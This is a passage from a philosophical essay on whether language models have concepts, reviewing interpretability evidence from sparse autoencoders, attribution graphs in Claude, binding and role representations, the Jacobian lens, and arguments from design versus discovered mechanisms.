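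Every SAE also starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. A model's concepts can't depend on the seed a researcher chose for an SAE, so at least some features must partly reflect the SAE. A cautious researcher could count a feature as a candidate concept only if it also appeared with other seeds, though this might exclude real concepts that a particular SAE missed.

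### Splitting, absorption and curved regions

Some of the differences between SAEs have a known cause. The penalty favours descriptions that use few features, and the description with the fewest features may not be the right one. Grindrod describes how this leads to *absorption*. Suppose one feature responds to women's names and another to the name "Lily". Both should be active whenever the text mentions Lily, but each active feature adds to the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by turning the general feature into one for women's names other than "Lily". Similarly, an SAE with a strong feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might learn a feature for all bridges except that one. Someone who examined only the SAE might conclude that the model doesn't represent the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge, when in fact the penalty caused the gap.

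Larger SAEs also *split* general features into more specific ones or merge several into combinations. In Grindrod's example, a small SAE learns five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE has room for six features, one for each combination of shape and colour, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE would have no feature for blue, although it might describe the activations more accurately. This matters for recombination, because the same model looks less systematic when described with separate features for blue squares and blue circles than when described as combining BLUE with SQUARE.

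Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that there is no particular size at which SAEs find the true units. They found that small SAEs missed features that larger ones had, while some features in larger SAEs were combinations of features in smaller ones. Grindrod considers this evidence preliminary because it relied on only two SAEs.

Bussmann and colleagues proposed a fix called the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. It divides its features into nested groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. When the first group works alone, there is no more specific feature to cover Lily, so training pushes the early features to be general. This reduces both absorption and the merging of features. But Grindrod sampled the most general group in one such SAE and found features for forms of the verb "to be" and for mathematical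 notation, which are general but not much like basic concepts.

A different problem arises if a concept isn't a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents things that vary continuously or in a cycle. They found that its activations for days of the week lie around a loop, with Thursday next to Wednesday. Ages and temperatures lie along curves, and colours form a curved surface. These curved shapes are examples of *manifolds*. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the centre of the Wednesday group to the centre of the Thursday group, the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

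An SAE can describe such a shape in two tidy ways. A small group of features can together specify every point on it, like coordinates on a map, or each feature can cover a small patch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix these solutions, with some features covering patches and others overlapping redundantly. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. With more, many redundant features responded to each point.

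This accounts for several of the earlier difficulties. Features can tile the same curve in many ways, so two SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different features and both be right. Strengthening one feature can push the activations off the curve into a region the model never uses, which would explain why steering is often unreliable. A label for one feature may also make little sense without the others. Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They admit that this method is unreliable, but consider it the best available for now.

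Their explanation suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one feature per concept. A model might represent WEDNESDAY as a position on a loop, for example, and so have the concept even though no single feature in its SAE corresponded to it. For BRIDGE, researchers might find a region of activation space with representations of footbridges at one end and viaducts at the other. They would then have to show that later processing treats the whole region as one kind of thing. The explanation doesn't address the concern raised by the random baselines, which is whether our tests can recognise the model's own features.

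### The interpreter's label

Even a feature that passes all these tests gets its name from an interpreter. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) discusses this problem for networks that classify pictures. Researchers had found a unit that responded to aeroplanes in a network that had learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Räz points out that the network may instead be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". The examples that activate a unit fit many descriptions, and the interpreter picks the one that comes naturally to people.

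Specificity tests rule out only those alternatives that predict different responses to the material tested. The Golden Gate Bridge is nearly always described as an orange suspension bridge in San Francisco. To find out whether the feature responds to the bridge itself or to this combination of properties, researchers could give the model a story in which the city has painted the bridge grey, or one about an orange copy in another country. Räz thinks that artificial examples and a combination of methods can partly overcome the problem. No set of examples rules out every alternative, though the same is true when we try to work out what another person means by a word.

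Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that we can interpret a network in terms of a concept without the network having that concept. He suggests that deep networks have *functional concept proxies*. A proxy for DOG plays the same causal role as the concept DOG in a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. Someone who votes for you at one meeting is your proxy in this sense, because they take over only that role.

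Boge withholds the word "concept" from neural networks mainly because people can enrich a concept by connecting it with others, and he doubts that training a network to minimise one fixed loss can produce this flexibility. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and end it with a concept linked to diabetes and antibiotics. Boge's examples come mainly from earlier networks, and he expected that attributing concepts would be easier to defend for systems with several kinds of input. Language models already connect topics far more widely than the image classifiers he discusses.

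Under this definition, whether something counts as a mere proxy also depends heavily on which tasks we choose. A child can't do everything with the concept of a tree that a botanist can, but we don't conclude that the child has only a proxy. To show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a mere proxy, a critic would need to find failures that someone with the concept wouldn't have, such as being unable to use a new fact about the bridge in an unfamiliar kind of problem. Boge's distinction is useful because it gives us a reason to look for these failures, which we can't find by listing the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

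He also describes the reverse case, in which a network succeeds by tracking something that people have no concept of. SAEs produce many features that nobody can label confidently. Some are probably artefacts, but others might be categories the model uses that are unfamiliar to us.

### Features and meaning holism

If SAEs do find separate units of meaning, this might seem to settle an old philosophical dispute over *holism*, the view that a word means what it does partly because of its relations to many or all of the other words in the language. Grindrod has argued that language models embody a kind of holism, because they represent words by how close their vectors are to one another. Features suggest instead that "king" may get its meaning from basic parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and that its closeness to "queen" merely results from the parts they share.

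Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of a word's meaning just because they add up to its activations. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could rebuild the words from a stock of columns, but this would reveal nothing about what the words mean. To be parts of meaning, features would also have to look like basic meanings, and most don't. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B includes features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. An SAE with tens of millions of features also has many more features than a language has words. In the *Moby-Dick* example, the feature for forms of "grow" supplies nearly all the meaning of "growing" by itself.

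Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning in addition to words and that, like words, they are related to one another by similarity. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the feature for Helen Keller is close to the one for Jane Goodall.

This is a good reply to the claim that features refute holism, but it doesn't show that holism is true of language models. An SAE produces a flat list of separate directions whatever the model is like, so their separateness is not evidence for Fodor's view that each concept has its meaning independently of the rest. The closeness of features isn't evidence that a feature's meaning *depends* on its neighbours either, since Fodor could accept that similar things have similar symbols. Steering doesn't settle the question, because when researchers turn up one feature, the rest of the network stays in place and the feature's effects depend on how later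 layers respond to it. An inferential role theorist would say that those connections give the feature its meaning, while Fodor would say that they are only what the model does with a symbol that already has a meaning.

Grindrod's version of holism requires the features to be countable, because it treats meanings as separate points in a network of similarities. Between any two directions there are infinitely many others, but Grindrod sees no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. That is plausible for those two, but less so for temperatures and colours if Bhalla and colleagues are right that the model's activations for them vary continuously and that its answers vary with the activations. Grindrod allows for some exceptions of this kind, such as the varying standards for "tall". Colour concepts may need a continuous space even if HELEN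 KELLER and BRIDGE don't.

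## Circuits: whether internal representations do the work of concepts

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to many descriptions of the bridge, and strengthening it makes Claude talk about the bridge. Neither fact shows that Claude uses the feature for inference, such as working out which state the bridge is in, or that Claude is capable of recombination, such as keeping track of whether the bridge or a nearby tunnel is closed. To find out how a model does either, researchers look for a *circuit*, the part of the network that causes a particular behaviour, and try to describe the steps it carries out.

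### How attribution graphs work

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that led to the model's output and of how those features affected one another. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which goes roughly like this:

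1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the units that process each token separately in Claude's layers. In place of those units it has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. They run a prompt through this *replacement model*. They copy the attention patterns from Claude, and add a correction wherever the replacement model's numbers differ from Claude's.
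3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They drop the features and connections that contribute little, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. They change some of these groups in Claude itself and check whether the results match the graph.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output as Claude by a different route. The researchers chose their groups and labels before seeing the results of the interventions. The way they intervene guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mainly on changes in what Claude writes.

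The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even for these prompts the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples therefore show that Claude sometimes computes an answer in a certain way, but not how often it does.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Claude:

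| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Claude gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

In the third and most informative intervention, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The Dallas prompt doesn't mention California, but Claude still gave California's capital, so the later step must have used whatever was in Texas's place. A representation of Texas connects a fact about Dallas with a fact about Austin, much as the symbol CATHY connects Sue's two beliefs about who is taller.

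However, when the researchers substituted something that wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to make the new features stronger to change the answer, so the step may be partly specialised for states. They also found evidence of a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

### Opposites in three languages

In the second case, the prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found that the three graphs had much the same structure, although a model could have learned a separate rule for each language. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the prompt's language and selected the right word for "large". Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

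The researchers changed each part of the computation separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
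- They replaced the features that tracked the language, and Claude answered the original question in a different language.

Attaching English features to a Chinese prompt would make little sense if Claude had separate rules for the two languages. The experiment is also a small test of recombination, since each part still worked when the researchers changed one of the others. But the researchers had to make the synonym features about six times as strong as in their original prompt, and a network in such an unusual state may not behave normally. The graphs also leave out an important step. The features for opposites seem to produce "large" partly by changing what the model attends to, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them.

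To see whether this sharing was common, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. However, Claude's multilingual features are connected more strongly to English words than to words in other languages, so English works as a default.

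### Keeping track of which thing is icy

A model that reads "The bridge is icy and the tunnel is closed" has to connect each thing with the right property. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this *binding*, and neither of the circuits above has to do it.

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found one way in which language models keep track of which property belongs to which thing. As Millière and Buckner describe the result, the model adds abstract "binding ID" vectors to its activations for things and their properties. It would add one vector to its activations for "bridge" and "icy" and another to those for "tunnel" and "closed". To identify which one is closed, it can find the thing with the same vector as "closed". The vectors don't encode anything about bridges or ice, so the model could use the same ones to record who owns a dog and who owns a cat.

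The evidence comes from specific binding tasks, and tags alone would not be enough for every sentence. In "Jerry loves Paul", giving both people and the relation the same tag would not show who loves whom. The model also has to represent each person's role.

### Fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models do this with *tensor product representations*, an older idea from cognitive science. Each item, or *filler*, has a vector, and so does each *role* it can play. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid. We then add up the grids for the whole sentence:

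**h** = Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ

Suppose the vector for Jerry is (1, 0) and the vector for Paul is (0, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of beloved be (0, 1). The two sentences then get different grids:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry loves Paul | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Paul loves Jerry | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If we had just added the four vectors, both sentences would have come out as (2, 2). We can also recover the lover from a grid by multiplying each row by the numbers for that role and adding up the results. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is Jerry, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Paul. With other vectors, recovery is still exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, though we may have to multiply by a different vector from the role's own.

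Zhang and McCoy tested how well such grids, after a linear transformation, match the activations of real networks. They began with small networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. The grids accounted for about 94% of the variation in these networks' activations. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the transformed grids, the networks gave the right output 99.97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grids capture the information these networks use.

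For language models, Zhang and McCoy used sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The grids accounted for more than 60% of the variation in three models' activations at the full stop. For models designed to summarise a sentence as a vector, the figure was over 90%. They also used their equation to construct probes and interventions, which worked about as well as the usual kinds.

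The results for language models are less conclusive about recombination than the fit suggests. Every sentence had the same form, and the researchers specified the roles themselves. A good fit might not show that a model represents "actor" similarly as subject and as object. If the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the linear transformation can give the two uses unrelated directions. Researchers could check this by fitting the equation to sentences in which "actor" is never the object, then testing whether the equation predicts the activations for sentences in which "actor" is the object.

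If models do bind fillers to roles, this would help answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that neural networks can't recombine representations systematically. Millière and Buckner report that people still disagree about whether such a model would implement a classical system of symbols, but the model could have concepts either way.

### Concepts available for reasoning and report

Having a concept like BRIDGE seems to require a state that a thinker can use for many purposes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in recent versions of Claude. They started with states that the model could put into words, then tested whether it also used them to reason.

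They found these states with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much a tiny change in each number at one layer changes each number at the final layer. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand texts, including the effects on later tokens, to get a single table J for each layer. They could then convert the activations **h** at that layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

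scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**))

Here norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into tokens. Averaging over many texts shows which tokens the activations would tend to make the model produce, whether or not it is about to produce them. The method also gives each token a direction in the activations, so researchers can replace one token's direction with another's.

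When Claude processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the token "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

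The direction for "spider" might have contained a trace of "8", so swapping the animals might have changed the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

The researchers then tested whether the model used the same direction to answer different questions. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and the model answered each one for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved a direction that was only weakly active before the swap. The swap worked best for countries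 and worst for numbers. The model may use numbers in some other form, or may calculate with small numbers without using internal states of this kind.

The experiment succeeded in only 40 to 53% of trials, but it addresses a gap in the evidence from probes and steering, because the same change to one state altered the answers to quite different questions. A direction also does more than make its own word more likely. When Claude was asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".

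### What the model can do without them

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude passages in one language, such as Spanish, and exchanged the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in the question that followed:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
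| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

They found a similar pattern in eight passages. "Spanish" scored highly in the lens during all four tasks, so a researcher looking only for information about the language would have found it in each. But the exchange mattered only when Claude had to name the language or reason about it. Claude must also have information about the language in another form, which it uses to write Spanish and to notice French.

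Sometimes information appeared in the lens only when a question required it. Claude can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break them in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens when it did this. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed these answers to 65 and S, but did not move the line breaks.

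This is close to Evans's distinction between tacit knowledge and beliefs. When Claude is only breaking lines, it uses information about their length for just one purpose, so the information looks like tacit knowledge. Once someone asks about the length, Claude can use the information for other purposes, even unusual ones such as finding the first letter of a number.

The states available for reasoning make up a small part of the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens could read and the rest, the readable part accounted for 6 or 7% of the variation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely reports in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model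 was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

The lens has two limitations that matter for concepts. It can directly name only things with single-token names, and it gives an unstructured list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all score highly, the list doesn't show how the model connects them, so the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues are better evidence for inference than for recombination. The researchers think the model may well organise these states further, for example by assigning roles to them.

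Most of the experiments also concern models that only Anthropic can examine in this way, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory behind the study. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the researchers added findings partly in response to their questions.

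That theory holds that people become conscious of something when it enters a *global workspace*, from which many specialised processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues report similarities to such a workspace in both function and structure. For example, Claude's middle layers amplify the directions found with the lens much more than they amplify random directions, as we would expect if many parts of the model used them. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also note that human thought includes images as well as words, whereas the states they found are tied to words. They did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems, which are essential to Shea's account of how people use concepts.

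### Whether a concept has to be one mechanism

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is around 92, and another determines that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two routes, so Claude's explanation was wrong.

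According to Beckmann and Queloz, this use of different mechanisms in parallel distinguishes language models from people. They argue that understanding connects facts that would otherwise be separate, and that a model reaches the highest form of understanding when it finds a compact circuit that accounts for many facts. Their evidence includes *grokking*, in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to do well on new ones. Its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time. But they think that in language models such circuits exist alongside cruder methods and don't replace them.

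Parallel routes needn't count against having a concept if the model reuses their parts across many tasks or if the routes lead to a common state. The feature that Claude uses to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. For example, Claude can work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Although the mechanism is unlike the method people learn at school, Claude also uses it outside explicit arithmetic problems.

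The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more of a problem because it could conflict with the route through Texas. If a story says that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, a model that reasons through Texas can use the new fact, but the shortcut will still make Austin a more likely answer. People have similar lapses, such as writing the previous year on a form in January, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a year.

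People probably also have more than one mechanism for some kinds of information. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with *blindsight*, in which patients with brain damage affecting part of their visual field can guess an object's location there better than chance while reporting that they saw nothing. The patients' brains use the information for guessing but not for reporting, much as Claude uses the length of a line to break it without having the number available. So the difference that Beckmann and Queloz describe may be one of degree.

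A 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues gives a stronger reason for doubt. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' movements well, then trained it further to predict the forces acting on them. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have adapted easily, but this one behaved as if it had learned rules that worked only for the original task. This is evidence that it lacked the concept of gravitational force. It is much weaker evidence that it lacked the concepts PLANET or ORBIT, since Kepler described orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The model was also trained only on orbits, so the result may tell us little about models trained on text about many subjects.

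Theories of concepts disagree about how much unity is necessary. Fodor's theory requires a single symbol that recurs in different thoughts, and the Texas features are a plausible candidate for one. The abilities view allows any number of mechanisms, as long as they give the thinker the right abilities. Millikan's account falls between these, since it allows a thinker to recognise the same thing in many ways but requires that what the thinker learns in one way be available in the others. For example, a model might have one mechanism for questions about the engineering of bridges and another for planning routes. If it is told that a certain bridge can now carry only three tonnes, and it repeats the new limit when asked about the bridge but still sends a ten-tonne lorry across, it is like Millikan's hungry person, who has stored two facts about yogurt without connecting them.

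## Ruling out from design compared with finding a mechanism

You can argue that a text-only model lacks the concept BRIDGE because it has never seen a bridge, and you don't need to examine the model to do so. But if you argue that a model has the concept because researchers found a state inside it that works like a concept, you need to examine the model very closely. These are different kinds of argument, open to different errors.

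### The two arguments

An argument from design is an *exclusion*. If C is a concept and M is a model, it has this form:

1. Having C requires R.
2. No system with design D can have R.
3. M has design D.
4. So M lacks C.

An argument from a mechanism is a *discovery*:

1. M has an internal state that meets conditions 1 to n.
2. Any system with such a state has C.
3. So M has C.

Both forms are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose R is perceptual contact with bridges and D is training on text alone. A philosopher who thinks people can get a concept from other speakers will deny that BRIDGE requires perceptual contact. An engineer may point out that the model takes images as input, so it doesn't have design D.

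The claim that D makes R impossible causes the most problems. People who commit the redescription fallacy accept it too quickly, and so do people who infer that a network has no symbols because nobody built any in. Butlin's argument that GPT-3 has no use for information about skin avoids this mistake, but it shows only that GPT-3 is unlikely to have a state about skin.

A discovery fails if the state doesn't meet the conditions. In an experiment described in *Representation in large language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a Llama model. The probes were between 72 and 97% accurate, but on negated versions of the statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. They had probably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements. A discovery also fails if the conditions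 aren't enough for having the concept. Harding's conditions for representation aren't enough, since a state that only helps a model choose between "is" and "are" could meet them.

A critic can rule out C without a full theory of it by showing that a model lacks one thing C requires. Researchers who want to show that a model has C need a complete list of conditions. If they find a state that unifies varied instances and supports inference, but don't know whether it recombines freely, they have some evidence that the model has the concept but can't yet conclude that it does.

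Both arguments need a premise about what it takes to have a concept. No experiment on a model can supply that premise, and experiments on people can't supply it by themselves. Some psychologists think that the concept HAMMER consists of simulations of seeing and using hammers. Some patients have lost the relevant motor abilities but can still name a hammer and say what it is for. This counts against the theory only if being able to do those two things is enough for having the concept, which a defender of the theory could deny.

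### The case for looking inside

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* gives the example of Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, either on her phone or in her head. She may also have tried every road, or followed a rule like "take every right turn" that happens to lead to the school. If she had come home without the children, she might still have had a perfect map and found the roads closed. So we can't tell from the result of her trip whether she had a map, and Yetman thinks we likewise can't tell from a language model's outputs whether it has representations.

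Yetman therefore proposes conditions that researchers can test inside a model. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the model can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. This is a discovery argument with a more modest conclusion, since Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are concepts.

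Yetman also argues that the main alternative, a look-up table, can't explain some of what models do. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original network. A table of moves from the training games would have had no entries for many of the test positions.

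Yetman concludes that representations are the only serious explanation left. This is too quick, because Maha's right-turn rule is neither a look-up table nor a map. Yetman discusses a similar rule that Tom McCoy and colleagues found in the language model BERT in 2019. BERT tended to label one sentence as following from another if all its words appeared in the other. By this rule, "the bridge was red" follows from "the lorry on the bridge was red". BERT did well on common tests of inference and badly on a test designed so that the rule would give wrong answers. Ruling out look-up tables therefore leaves open whether a model has one representation of bridges or many separate rules of thumb.

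Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes a similar case about intelligence. He was responding to Microsoft researchers who had concluded from GPT-4's answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. A thinker has to process symbols at least partly because of what they mean, and a good mimic could give the same answers without doing so. He imagines two models that assess mortgage applications and reject every Hispanic applicant. One tracks an irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Only the second seems to have anything like the concept HISPANIC, and we could not tell from their decisions which model that was.

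His real example is GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 117 million parameters. Given a sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the shops" and breaks off just before saying whom John gave some milk to, the model answers "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit responsible and argued that it works like this:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (John, Mary, John).
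2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. Someone who understood the sentence might use the fact that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves. If we changed the opening to "After John and Mary went to the shops and Mary paid", both names would occur twice and the procedure would have no name left to output, but a person would still answer "Mary". Researchers can therefore use what they know about the mechanism to choose the next behavioural test.

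Grzankowski thinks Othello-GPT does better, assuming that its representation of the board affects its moves because of what it represents. He admits he can't say exactly what intelligence requires, but he doesn't need to for GPT-2 Small, because it is much easier to agree that discarding repeated names isn't understanding "give" than to agree on what understanding is. The same approach could work for concepts in clear cases. It will be less useful in the cases people disagree about, where a model's mechanisms look partly like ours.

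### Why a failed search shows so little

An argument from a model's design can prove that the model lacks a concept, if its premises are true. Failing to find the concept inside the model is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't detect. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which a child can't follow the clues but an adult might.

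Yetman thinks that if every probe researchers try fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how different the probes are. With Othello-GPT, for example, training more linear probes to read the colour of each disc would not have helped, because the researchers needed different labels.

Interventions can also miss a state that matters, because removing it may change nothing if another state can produce the same result. Similarly, if lightning strikes a house during a kitchen fire and either could burn it down, preventing only one would not save the house. Yetman notes that researchers, unlike fire investigators, can rerun the same event as often as they like and remove a different cause each time. But when either of two states is enough, they have to remove both at once to see an effect. The replacement model for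 Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which makes about 450 trillion pairs. Testing them all isn't practical, so researchers have to guess which features can substitute for each other.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss a concept, because they leave out part of the activations and may break up a concept that isn't a single direction. For all these reasons, failing to find a feature for bridges doesn't show that the model has no concept of bridges.

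Finding a different mechanism that explains a model's answers is better evidence that a concept is absent than failing to find the concept. Wang and colleagues found a procedure in GPT-2 Small that explains its answers without an understanding of giving. This evidence covers only one kind of sentence, though, and the model might use information about giving in others.

### The cost of a complete search

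Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, give mathematical reasons to doubt that computers will ever search a network so thoroughly that finding no mechanism would show there is none. They consider a researcher who can see and change everything in a network and wants to know whether some circuit of at most a certain size is enough to produce the network's output. One version of the problem requires the circuit to do this for a single input, and the other requires it for every possible input.

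They prove that both versions are *NP-hard*. This means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a polynomial of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. One of their proofs uses a well-known hard problem, which is to find out whether a group of *k* people at a party all know each other. They show how to turn any party into a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of

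k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units if and only if the party includes such a group. For a group of ten, the circuit has 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 units. A fast way of finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast way of solving the party problem, and nobody has found one.

Approximate answers are also hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. They conclude that being able to see and change everything in a network doesn't make it easy to understand.

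These results are less discouraging for circuit discovery than they sound. They concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. They are also about multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers and form part of them. A researcher doesn't need to find the *smallest* circuit to show that a model has a concept. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by the same researchers, also shows that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

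The results matter more for showing that a small circuit is absent. Anyone can check a proposed circuit for a particular input by running it. After a failed search, we are left with the claim that no small circuit exists, and there is no known quick way to check that.

Most researchers also can't search inside the best-known models. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-4, which some estimates put at about 1.7 trillion parameters. Outsiders can question such a model but can't probe its activations, so they have to rely on the developer's own experiments or study open models and hope that the results carry over. Secrecy also limits what we can rule out from design. To apply Butlin's argument to a commercial chatbot, we would have to know what its developer rewarded during post-training. The counting argument needs only a rough upper limit on the model's size.

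### The case for reasoning from design

A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that would fail, because conservation of energy rules out all such machines, whatever their design. If we had an equally well-confirmed law about what concepts require, ruling models out from their design would often be the better method. It would take little work, it would apply to models nobody had built yet, and artefacts of interpretability methods would not affect it.

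We already rely on design to rule out capacities in simple machines. We can tell that a pocket calculator lacks the concept BRIDGE without opening it. Similarly, Block was confident that his conversation machine was unintelligent because he had specified how the programmers would build it. Ruling out capacities from design has a poor record with language models mostly because people have relied on disputed requirements or treated what is unlikely as impossible.

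Ruling something out from design covers a whole class of systems. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, for example, applies to every transformer that meets its assumptions. Finding a mechanism gives a result about one model, and often only for certain prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that seemed to explain a behaviour but proved unreliable on different kinds of input. When a company releases a new version of its model, researchers have to look for the state again.

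New inputs and training affect the two arguments differently. If a developer adds images to a model's training, an argument about text-only models no longer applies to that model, though it isn't refuted. Further training could also change a state that researchers had found. Connecting the model to a traffic service doesn't change its weights, so if it had a state for bridges before, it still has one. But anyone who had argued that the model couldn't have the concept BRIDGE because it had no current contact with the world would have to reconsider.

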